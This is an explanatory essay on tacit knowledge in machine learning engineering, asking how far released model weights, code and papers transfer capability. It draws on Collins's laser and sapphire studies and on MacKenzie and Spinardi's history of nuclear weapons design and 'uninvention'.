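# Tacit knowledge in machine learning engineering: what released weights, code and papers do and do not transfer

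## What a model release contains and what tacit knowledge is

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people need to do something but that nobody has put into words, diagrams or code, and perhaps nobody could. Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy without meeting. The difference matters in machine learning engineering, the work of training AI models and keeping them running, because when a laboratory publishes a model, other people get files. Whether they also get the ability to run the model well, change it or build the next one depends on how much of the makers' skill went into those files.

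*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists wider research and a decentralisation of power among the benefits of models that anyone can download. Both benefits, and the hopes for AI policy that rest on them, depend on the downloaders being able to do something with what they have.

### The files

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. To train it, engineers repeatedly feed it text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. When training stops, the weights contain whatever the model has learned.

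Weights need inference code to run. This code loads them into processors, passes in the user's text and turns the network's output back into words. Much of this software is generic. For instance, the free programs vLLM and SGLang run models from many developers, once someone has added support for each model's design.

The other artifacts concern how the weights were made. Training code is the software that trained the model, usually across hundreds or thousands of processors at once. Training data is the text, images and exercises the model was trained on. Developers describe the design, data and results in a technical report, in as much detail as they choose. A training log, which laboratories seldom publish, is a dated record of a training run (one continuous attempt to train a model, often lasting weeks). It includes the crashes, restarts and changes of mind that developers tend to leave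 out of a finished report.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not the training data or the full training code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current example. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so running the model requires a group of processors and software that can split it among them. Huawei has announced support for the model on its own AI hardware. The public rarely learns whether engineers did this kind of work from the released files alone or with the developer's help.

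On its Kimi blog, Moonshot described K3.1 Pro as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for the attempts that succeed. The tasks came from hundreds of domains. To manage them, Moonshot's engineers reworked the training framework, the scheduling of attempts, the sealed-off computers in which the model acts, and a shared platform for checking the quality of the training environments. A competitor can learn from this list that Moonshot thought such a platform was worth the effort, but not how its engineers recognise a bad environment.

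A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, is one example. An outsider can restart its training partway through or look up the text it learned from. But the release does not include the processors or a full record of what the team tried and dropped.

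Small omissions from a model's documentation can matter a lot. Casper and colleagues review attempts to make models safer by filtering dangerous material out of their training data. Several teams found that this sharply reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, but another team found that its version of filtering did not work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The results seem to depend on exactly how the filtering is done. The cases are hard to compare because developers often don't document how much data they filtered or how much computing they used to do it.

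### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi began *Tacit Knowing* (1962) by observing that there are things we know but cannot tell. He later put this more famously as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people ride bicycles without knowing how they keep their balance, or with a mistaken idea of how they do it. They recognise a familiar face at a glance, although any description they could give would fit millions of others. The British police at the time had witnesses assemble a suspect's likeness from slides of 550 facial features, and even then the result was only one clue among several.

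Polanyi explained this by separating what a person attends to from what a person relies on. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat; if he looks at the bat, he loses the stroke. He cannot study the bat while relying on it, so he cannot say much about what he is doing with it. Researchers can film a skilled movement and break it into steps, but a learner who has mastered every step must still work out how to join them. Written instructions, whether for swimming or for installing software, likewise work only so far as the reader can supply what the writer could not say.

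The sociologist Harry Collins complained in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that "tacit" had come to cover both unstated knowledge and knowledge that cannot be stated. He divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it from being stated.

**Relational tacit knowledge** goes unstated for ordinary reasons. A warehouseman knows where every part is, and nobody has made a catalogue because asking him is easier. Or an expert explains a job carefully but skips a step because it doesn't occur to him that anyone might not know it. Machine learning papers are full of such gaps. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces many of them to authors who assume that their readers know the earlier literature. These authors mention a component, but the version they used is in the code of another paper they cite. Anyone could write down a single piece of relational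 knowledge, but Collins argued that writing down all of it at once is hopeless, partly because the writer would have to know what every reader already knows.

**Somatic tacit knowledge** is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. The standard example is riding a bicycle, even though Polanyi himself published the rule for it. A rider who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side with a radius r proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. The further the rider tips, or the slower the bicycle goes, the tighter the curve must be. The rule doesn't help a learner, who would fall before calculating r. Collins remarks that on a small asteroid with almost no gravity, a person could ride by following the instructions. A machine with fast enough reactions could do so on Earth.

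Machine learning engineers work at keyboards, so a strict counterpart is hard to find. The closest is probably the engineer who glances at the graph of a model's error during training and knows that the run is going wrong before being able to say which part of the curve shows it. Li and colleagues use "somatic" more loosely, for decisions that an engineer can settle only by running the code and watching, such as how to keep the arithmetic stable or how to schedule the training. The difficulty of these decisions doesn't come from the human body, and a program could settle them by trial and error, given enough time.

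**Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a community, and people learn it by living in one. Balancing a bicycle is the same everywhere, but riding in traffic requires knowing when to make eye contact with drivers, and the habits that work in Amsterdam are wrong for Delhi. These habits also change, so any list of them becomes outdated. In machine learning, Li and colleagues give as examples a field's standard ways of preparing data and its shared training tricks. Collins regards collective tacit knowledge as the central kind. He cannot foresee how anyone would make it explicit, though he allows that some future science of social life might.

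Li and colleagues are far more hopeful, and part of the reason is their definition. They built an AI agent, a program in which a language model writes code, runs it and acts on the outcome, to reproduce published papers. Let Φ be the set of decisions that one must get right to reproduce a paper. Let R₀ be the paper's own text, and R₃ that text plus the cited papers with their code, the output of trial runs, and implementations from the wider field. Tacit knowledge is then

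K = { φ ∈ Φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ },

that is, every decision φ that the agent cannot determine from the text alone but can determine from the larger pile. A decision that no quantity of files and trial runs would settle is not in K at all. An agent could therefore recover the whole of K while the most stubborn part of what Collins meant by collective knowledge stayed out of reach.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects to Collins's claim that balancing a bicycle is less tacit than it looked because a robot could do it by formula. It argues that this confuses the task with the knowledge, since a robot's ability to balance doesn't change how a cyclist knows how to ride. The objection seems right about knowledge, but it matters less for model releases, because a recipient wants a working model and will accept a method that bypasses the makers' skill. It does imply that when a tool does a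 job, that doesn't mean anyone has written down what the expert knew, so the expert may be needed again if the tool fails.

### Tacit or merely withheld

A release may omit a detail that its holders could state but prefer not to. This is withheld knowledge, such as a trade secret. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, classes secrets as relational tacit knowledge because outsiders experience them in the same way and acquire them in the same way, through contact with someone who knows. But the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons design, defined tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", as quoted in Carrigan (2007), *Learning to build the bomb*. Their definition excludes a secret recipe that someone has written down.

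For model releases the narrower definition is more useful, because withheld knowledge and tacit knowledge need different remedies. A company may disclose what it has withheld because it chooses to, a customer pays or a government compels it, and one document may then be enough. When nobody is trying to conceal anything, the knowledge takes longer to transfer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes several ways this happens. Scientists visit each other's laboratories and notice what nobody had thought to mention. Sometimes a field comes to understand why a certain habit matters, and people can then write it down; until then it spreads only through contact. Or someone builds a device that carries out the whole procedure for people who lack the skill, which is known as black-boxing.

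Withheld knowledge and tacit knowledge look identical from outside. Moonshot may have a written checklist for identifying bad training environments, which it could publish tomorrow. Or its engineers may recognize a bad one without being able to explain how, in which case the company could not publish the criterion. A rough test is how new hires learn the job. If they do it well after a week with the internal documents, the company was withholding the knowledge, but if they need a year beside a colleague, the knowledge is tacit. Outsiders can seldom run this test, so claims about what a laboratory "keeps in its people's heads" deserve some suspicion.

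### Use, adapt, rebuild

"Having" a model can mean any of three abilities, and they ask very different things of the recipient.

| Ability | Artifacts that serve it | What the recipient needs beyond the files |
|---|---|---|
| **Use**: run the model as well as its makers do | Weights, inference code | Enough processors; the makers' settings and input format; a way to notice that the output has got worse |
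| **Adapt**: change the model for a new purpose | Weights; training code helps | Examples of the new task; some computing; judgement about what the change has damaged |
| **Rebuild**: train a comparable or better model | Training code, data, technical report, training log; checkpoints help | A large cluster for weeks or months; money for failed attempts; people who can tell early that a run is going wrong |

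Use is the most durable of the three. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, it went back to the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues note that people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

Adapting released models is already common. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further on new examples, to disable their safeguards. The released files are therefore enough for at least this kind of change. But disabling safeguards is easy, so it is weak evidence about whether a hospital could turn the same weights into a reliable diagnostic assistant.

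Rebuilding draws on everything else that goes into a model, which Casper and colleagues list as talent, data, compute and infrastructure. Inexperience also does more harm here. They point out that poor data filtering may show only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it can mean starting again from scratch. Such slow feedback makes it impractical for a team to learn everything by trial and error.

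### Where the two positions part

One position is that the know-how for a complicated technology is held by the people who have made it work, and that others learn it mainly by working beside them. Collins argued this from laser building. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued it from nuclear weapons, and thought that losing everyone with the skill could amount to the weapon's "uninvention".

The opposing view is that releasing a model's artifacts also transfers its capability, because a copy of the weights is exact and performs the same calculation for whoever has it. On this view, any skill still needed gets built into standard tools or can be worked out by experiment, which AI agents can increasingly do on their own.

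The two views lead to different expectations. If the released artifacts are enough, outside companies that serve the same weights should match the makers' own service, and a published fix should close any gap. A competent stranger should also be able to reproduce a published result from the published materials without writing to the authors. For training at scale, a public recipe should let a new team avoid the failures that the first team went through, but this is harder to judge because few teams can afford to try.

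The last disagreement is about the movement of people. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, describe tacit knowledge as something scientists can gain "only through social interaction". If that is right, capability should follow staff from one laboratory to another, and laboratories that nobody from the original team has joined or visited should lag behind. If an isolated group worked out the missing steps by itself, Collins and Evans would have to either drop the word "only" or say that the knowledge had never been tacit.

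## The case that skill stays with people, from laser building

Much of the evidence for this view goes back to a student dissertation. In 1971 Harry Collins, a master's student in sociology at the University of Essex, wanted to see how scientists learn to build something new. He had read Ludwig Wittgenstein and Thomas Kuhn, so he expected this to be more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information. He had not heard of Polanyi. In the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he recalled that he added the term "tacit knowledge" only after a journal referee told him that was his subject. The journal published the work as *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974).

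### A device that either works or does not

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser is a carbon dioxide laser. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure, but an electric current through dense gas tends to collapse into a spark instead of energising the gas evenly. The TEA laser's inventors sent the current in pulses too short for a spark to form. They also sent it across the tube instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. Their employer, a Canadian defence laboratory that Collins calls "Origin", had a laser running early in 1968 and announced it two years later, when nobody else had got past about half an atmosphere of pressure.

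This laser was good for studying how skill passes between people because it was cheap to build and it was obvious whether it worked. It cost £500 to £2,000, most of which went on mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Lack of money was therefore seldom a good explanation when a laboratory failed to build a working one. When the laser did work, its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Success is seldom so clear in machine learning, where a rebuilt model may be slightly worse than the original and people can then argue about whether the attempt failed.

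In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, by asking each one who else was doing the work. Two were government laboratories and five were university departments. TEA lasers would not be on sale for some months. He toured the laboratories and interviewed their scientists at length, and later did the same at the five laboratories in the United States and Canada from which the technique had reached Britain. The events were recent, and he could look at the lasers and ask why one differed from another.

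### What the builders got from each other

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Of the twelve links Collins drew to show the main transfers of know-how, four involved somebody moving for a long period, as a visiting fellow, a student on placement or a temporary worker. The other eight needed only visits and telephone calls, so the study is better evidence for the value of contact than for the need to hire people from other laboratories.

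Contact passed on the skill only when the source laboratory had already built a working laser. Scientists told Collins about two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built one, and both failed. These failures are some of the strongest evidence in the study, because such a person could have passed on anything that can be written down.

Contact didn't guarantee success either. Laboratories often came back from a visit, built a laser that failed, and had to visit or telephone again. One British group, too new to the field to be among the seven, built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser. The copy didn't work, they couldn't explain why, and they gave up.

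The people at the source could not always have helped, because they did not fully understand the device. One told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the more advanced version worked. That version came about by accident, when the inventors added a row of wires to disturb the electric field. Their reason for doing so turned out to be wrong, but the discharge improved.

Two details show how this ignorance affected people who wanted to copy the laser. A scientist at Origin looked at another laboratory's laser and saw that its success depended on the inductance of the transformer, a part people then thought insignificant. Inductance is the tendency of a wire or coil to resist a sudden change in current, which matters in a device that depends on very short pulses. He said that only previous experience had let him notice it. The second detail comes from Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021),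 where Collins explained that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Anyone who had seen a working laser copied the awkward metal frame that held the heavy capacitor up close to the electrode, but people working from the circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams do not normally show wire length.

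For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved surface of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another had cut the shape roughly with templates and a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail; both of their lasers worked. Collins estimated that talking to the second British laboratory could have saved the first perhaps six months and £2,000.

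Builders overlooked the importance of the inductance, and the source insisted on an electrode requirement that turned out to be unnecessary. Fuller instructions from the same people would not have fixed either problem and might have made the second one worse. Machine learning researchers can make both mistakes when they write a paper. They may credit their result to a new component when it came from an ordinary setting that they never varied, and a reader who follows them faithfully will then work on the wrong component.

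### Sapphire, and five reasons why knowledge fails to travel

Nearly thirty years later Collins studied a harder case, the measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion, which physicists express as a quality factor, or Q. They wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to match them, but until 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million.

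The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, sets it vibrating in a vacuum and records how quickly the vibration dies away. Friction in the thread or its clamp drains energy, as does any air left in the chamber, and each loss makes the measured Q too low. A falsely high reading is much harder to get by accident.

In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls "Checkhov" then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group still had a piece of Russian sapphire and tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks, but never measured a Q above 20 million. Checkhov then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after another week's work the group measured a Q above 100 million. A member of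 the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford, with an American crystal and no Russian present. This is good evidence that the Glasgow scientists had acquired the skill and that one of them took it to Stanford.

Collins used the case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that one scientist can gain from another in person. (His division of tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective came later.) He was writing about laboratory physics, so the machine learning examples below are illustrations rather than findings.

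*Concealed knowledge* is what the original scientists keep to themselves, or leave out because the journal has no room. Checkhov, for instance, did his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. A published report would not normally mention the vacuum used in trial runs. In machine learning, a company may hide the proportions of its training data mix, or academic authors may cut a list of settings to fit a page limit.

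With *mismatched salience*, the two sides attend to different things, so one doesn't think to explain and the other doesn't think to ask. The Glasgow group hung its crystals on long threads, like those in a full-sized detector. Checkhov used very short threads, which are less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Russians had published a drawing of a short suspension, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic. Suppose a team trains a model with software that always shuffles its documents, so the team has no reason to mention the shuffling. A recipient whose software reads the documents in date order gets a worse model, and may spend weeks looking for the fault in the network's design.

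*Ostensive knowledge* has to be pointed at or demonstrated. Braginsky and two co-authors had written in a book that it was important to have a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, but there are no words for the exact amount. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow scientists took up the ear method and found that only some of them had the right kind of skin. In machine learning, a phrase like "we removed low-quality web pages" is also too vague to show exactly which pages were removed. A newcomer would learn more by going through a few dozen pages with someone who had made the decisions. That person could also publish the pages with the decisions marked, so this kind of knowledge is easier to pass on in machine learning than in a physics laboratory.

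The fourth kind, *unrecognized knowledge*, passes from one person to another without either of them noticing. For example, builders copied the short wires in the early lasers before anyone knew that they mattered. A machine learning team might likewise depend on a default value in its software that nobody has looked at for years. The team will not mention the value in its paper, because it does not know that the value matters, but it will pass the value on if it releases the code.

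The last kind is *uncognized or uncognizable knowledge*, such as the ability to speak one's native language grammatically without knowing how. Collins thought none of this had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of physics. In machine learning, it might include a sense of which comparisons other researchers will accept as fair. If so, established laboratories would seldom need to teach it to each other, but a government department or a company new to the field might lack it entirely.

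The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to keep going. They had tended to accept a reading once several runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. They came to trust the Russian result before they had seen any high reading, and they kept trusting it through months of failure. Someone who downloads a language model needs less trust, because they can run it and see that such a model can be built, though not how many attempts it took.

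Collins suggested that scientists should publish how much time and how many runs a result takes. In his invented example, a team reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs of two hours each. A model's developers could do the same for their training runs, though this would make them look less competent than their rivals.

Personal contact was not the only way to get a high Q, however. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result, hanging its crystal on tungsten wire. This fits badly with the later claim by Collins and Evans that scientists gain tacit knowledge "only" through social interaction. The sapphire case better supports the weaker claim that contact saves time. Glasgow succeeded after three weeks of shared work, spread over about a year, when twenty years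 of publications had not been enough.

### How much weight the laser study can bear

The most obvious alternative explanation for the laser builders' difficulties is that people were hiding things, which Collins himself reported. Nobody refused a visit outright, but some laboratories showed only part of their equipment, and some scientists answered questions without volunteering anything. One said that he had always told the truth but not the whole truth. The universities saw each other as competitors, and small laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and make faster progress. The British laboratory that helped the others most was a government defence establishment so far ahead that it had little to fear from them.

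Origin also withheld information. One of its scientists said that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough to let anyone else do it. Companies that bought a licence to make the laser received engineers' drawings and continuing advice. The failure of the published articles therefore does not show that these fuller documents would have failed. The fact that licensees received advice as well as drawings may suggest that the drawings alone were not enough, but it does not prove it.

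People can also have reasons for describing their knowledge as impossible to write down. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) argues that people use the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge in labour disputes and to defend their professional independence. An engineer who seems irreplaceable can ask for more money, and so can a company whose methods seem impossible to copy.

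But secrecy cannot explain the electrodes, because whoever supplied the equations gave too much precision. Nor can it explain why almost nobody recognized the transformer's importance. These two details therefore support the argument about tacit knowledge better than the general failure to build lasers from papers does.

The sample is also weak, both because seven laboratories are few and because Collins found them by asking each laboratory to name others. That method could easily miss a laboratory that had no contacts and built the laser from the literature. Collins knew this and looked for isolated builders in three other ways. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country found three of his seven laboratories, a check of grant applications found four, and a search for papers citing the original work found one. None of these checks found a new laboratory, but each missed at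 least three that were already on his list. If the checks were independent, and an isolated laboratory was as easy to find as the others, all three would have missed it about one time in five (4/7 × 3/7 × 6/7). A group working alone was probably harder to find, which would make the chance of missing it higher.

The story has also become stronger in the retelling, because Collins later described the papers as more informative. In 1974 he called the early articles little more than claims to priority, and some of the scientists thought them more misleading than helpful. In 2021 he told Physics Today that there had been "very good information in the journals". He went further in a passage from his 2010 book, quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*. There he wrote that scientists working only from papers failed even though some of the papers included machining instructions and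 manufacturers' part numbers.

In the 1974 paper, Collins mentions just one article of that sort, which he calls unusually detailed. It gave scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. One American university laboratory trying to build a laser from it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have another firm machine them. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work. He went on interviewing laser builders and may have learned of later failures, but what he reported at the time supports only the weaker claim that the builders did not trust a very detailed article without speaking to its authors. Whatever they learned in one telephone call would probably have fitted in a short correction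 to the article.

Collins has since conceded something close to this. In his reply to reviewers of the 2010 book, he says that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational, the kind that people could write down a piece at a time, and that all his earlier writings had mixed the three kinds of tacit knowledge together. The laser study therefore shows that the builders' knowledge had stayed unwritten, not that it was impossible to write down.

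*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether some of this skill was knowledge at all. If the early builders had no idea that the length of the wire mattered, they were copying a feature that happened to work, not using knowledge they couldn't express. The point is fair. Anyone who can copy the object closely enough benefits from features that nobody understands, without needing to learn anything from its makers. But the copier has no way to tell which features can safely change.

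One of the main purposes of repeating an experiment is to learn which differences matter, since no two experiments are identical in every respect, according to Labinger (1995) in *Science as Culture*. Labinger, a chemist, was criticising a later account in which Collins helped a scientist build a laser, and he thought Collins had played this purpose down. The banister rail example supports Labinger. The Americans who used the rail discovered something about the electrodes that the source laboratory, judging by its instructions, did not know. If recipients often make such discoveries, the original team's advantage may shrink faster than a picture of masters and apprentices would suggest.

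The sociologist Trevor Pinch, who had written with Collins, raises a different objection in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins* (2013). He questions some of Collins's empirical examples and the conclusions Collins draws from them. He also sees a tension between two of Collins's best-known ideas. Saying that one scientist has the tacit knowledge and another lacks it treats the skill as something real. But Collins also described an "experimenters' regress". When scientists disagree about what an experiment ought to find, they need to know the right result to judge whether someone has repeated it competently, but they need competent experiments to establish the right result. They eventually settle the matter by agreement. If so, "having the skill" could just mean that one's colleagues accept one's results.

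Collins had already answered part of this criticism in his 2001 paper, which confined the regress to disputes about what the right outcome is. Nobody disputed what a working laser should do, so he could tell who had the skill. In the interview with Fetz and Collins, he contrasts this with the early gravitational wave detectors, where physicists could not agree on whether a working detector ought to detect anything. The answer seems sound for the laser, but it does not address Pinch's doubts about particular examples, some of which, like the failed exact copy, rest on a single group's report. It also implies that the argument is weaker wherever the test of success is unclear. An outsider who fails to match a published machine learning score may lack some know-how, or the score may have been a fluke, and the failure alone does not show which.

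The electrodes in Collins's study prove that scientists who had built a working laser in the early 1970s could be wrong about which of its features mattered. Collins based his larger claim, that all scientific knowledge is partly tacit, on a philosophical argument and offered the laser as an illustration. He warned that the case was unusually favourable. The field was so new that nobody had learned its craft as a student, and the work was practical, so much of the skill showed in visible objects. Machine learning is also young and practical. But each laser builder had to make a new device out of wire and metal, and a slightly longer wire could ruin it, whereas everyone who downloads a model gets exactly the same weights. They face the laser builders' difficulty only with whatever the download leaves out.

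## The case from nuclear weapons, and the idea of uninvention

The laser builders were small groups with little money, and a bigger budget might have substituted for a visit. Nuclear weapons are a better test because governments have given bomb programmes enormous sums, and some of those programmes began with a detailed description of a weapon that had already worked.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi asked how much such a description helps a newcomer. They drew on published histories and interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, most of them from the two American design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so they deal with how people learned and organised the work.

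The two sociologists argued against the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. That belief is sound for explicit knowledge, because once thousands of libraries hold a physics textbook, only a social catastrophe could get rid of it. But people lose skills they don't practise, and a skill disappears when everyone who has it dies without teaching it. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age technique of chipping flint into tools, but they had to work it out for themselves and cannot be sure the original toolmakers used the same method.

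As with the laser, people seldom disagree about whether a bomb has worked, though they may argue for years about why a test failed.

### A laboratory planned for 43 people

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five lectures to the first recruits at Los Alamos, where the United States was about to design the atomic bomb. He could already explain, with numbers, the idea of the weapon and much of the nuclear physics behind it. Some physicists thought little would remain to be done once other sites had produced the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because the work there would be too easy.

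The staffing plans reflected this confidence. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, which John Manley drew up that autumn, had places for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

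Some of the extra people purified plutonium, which the laboratory had decided to do on site. Many others did engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple. For example, the physicists had assumed they could get one major component from the army or navy, but no existing one was suitable, so they had to develop it. In the spring of 1944 they discovered that plutonium from the new reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples tested earlier. They abandoned one of their designs that July, and colleagues had to persuade Oppenheimer not to resign.

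The design that replaced it depended on a branch of physics that most of the staff did not know well. Their early work on it was too formal and mathematical, and they developed much of their physical intuition by talking with Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience in the field. The laboratory also hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling very small samples.

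The physics that Serber could teach in lectures was not enough to build a bomb, but only some of what was missing was tacit. Once somebody had measured how reactor-made plutonium behaved, one line in a report could pass that on. Taylor's intuition and the biologists' handiwork are better examples of tacit skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the physicists may mainly have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. They think the historical record is evidence against this, but the historians who compiled it had not been asking this question.

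For someone who wants to rebuild a language model, a technical report may resemble Serber's lectures. It can be correct and quantitative and still leave out most of the work the staff will have to do.

### What the designers said about their craft

By the late 1980s, nuclear weapons design had become routine enough that some designers found it dull. Designers simulated explosions with large computer programs called codes. A typical American code had between 100,000 and a million lines. If explicit knowledge could ever replace the designers' skill, it should have done so in these laboratories, which had always had the world's fastest computers.

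The designers said it had not. One said even the latest codes left out major pieces of physics. Another said the codes explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers corrected the codes against the results of real nuclear tests, and thought a prediction pretty good if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it.

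Designers made up the difference with "judgment", a feel for what will work, which parts of a code to trust and which small changes matter. Younger designers learned it by working beside senior ones, who checked their calculations and their interpretations of test results. Even someone with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write down the craft in a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". One interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy.

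Secrecy cannot easily explain why these recruits took five or ten years to learn, because they worked inside the laboratories with colleagues who wanted them to learn. Their knowledge counts as tacit by the rough test of how long a new hire has to spend beside a colleague. However, some of the time may have been spent waiting for tests. Nuclear tests were expensive and became politically sensitive, so a designer might not see many in ten years. By one account, only about one proposal in twenty got onto the test schedule.

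The factories depended on unwritten knowledge too. One weapons specialist wrote that documentation "has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", and that workers learned to fill in what their instructions left out. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, a designer had to decide whether it mattered. Livermore's designers were handling 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system. Engineers tried several instruments for checking the result of one manufacturing step, but none worked as well as the human eye.

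The designers had a reason to talk this way, because governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and the designers' case against a ban was stronger if their work depended on judgement that only tests could train. MacKenzie and Spinardi noticed this conflict of interest and looked for people who did not share it. A minority of laboratory staff favoured a ban, and they did not deny that tacit knowledge played a role. The computer specialists might have gained from claiming that their codes were enough, but they did not claim this, and some gave good reasons why the codes fell short.

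This is a fair answer to the charge of special pleading, but nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons, in which a slight change could ruin the result. One source described the physics of simpler weapons as "quite forgiving". A newcomer who wants a crude weapon may not need an expert's judgement. Similarly, a team training the largest model anyone has attempted may need skills that a team repeating a model from two years ago does not.

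The best evidence from inside the laboratories comes from older interviewees' memories of the three-year pause in US testing that began in 1958. During the pause, people came to trust the codes more, especially the younger staff, although the codes' predictions had not changed. Towards the end, some senior colleagues left. When testing resumed, one test showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected certain weapons, which cast doubt on many others in the arsenal.

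### Copying a bomb that had already worked

Two countries that had a full description of a nuclear bomb tried to build one. If the description had been enough, each should have succeeded much faster than the Americans, who had started from nothing.

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided with his colleagues that copying it would be safer than completing a design of their own. He asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. The project took four years, slightly longer than the American one. Khariton said later that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. They had the most trouble with the engineering, because the scientists had little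 experience of mass production.

Britain had people as well as information, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but they helped to compile a manual from memory, and Fuchs, not yet exposed as a spy, was especially useful. They could explain the bomb's principle and list its components, but they often did not know how to make a component because none of them had done that job in America. In 1944 planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 it had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The first test came five years after the project began.

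MacKenzie and Spinardi also stress that the British bomb differed from the American one. This seems weaker evidence than the delays. The British team changed the design to make the weapon safer to carry on an aircraft, so nobody knows whether they could have made a faithful copy.

The following table uses the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi give for the five countries whose programmes are best documented.

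| Country | What it had from an earlier programme | Years to first atomic test | Further years to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | 3 (1942–45) | 7 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description, but no people | 4 (1945–49) | 4 |
| Britain | More than twenty Los Alamos veterans and a manual | 5 (1947–52) | 5 |
| France | No design or designers that historians know of | 5 (1955–60) | 8 |
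| China | Soviet training and equipment, and fragments of design data | About 9 (1955–64) | 3 |

No later programme was faster than the first. But each country's total includes the time it took to build an industry that could produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and the Soviet Union had to build its industry after the war had devastated the country. Nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken, so MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to draw any conclusion about design time.

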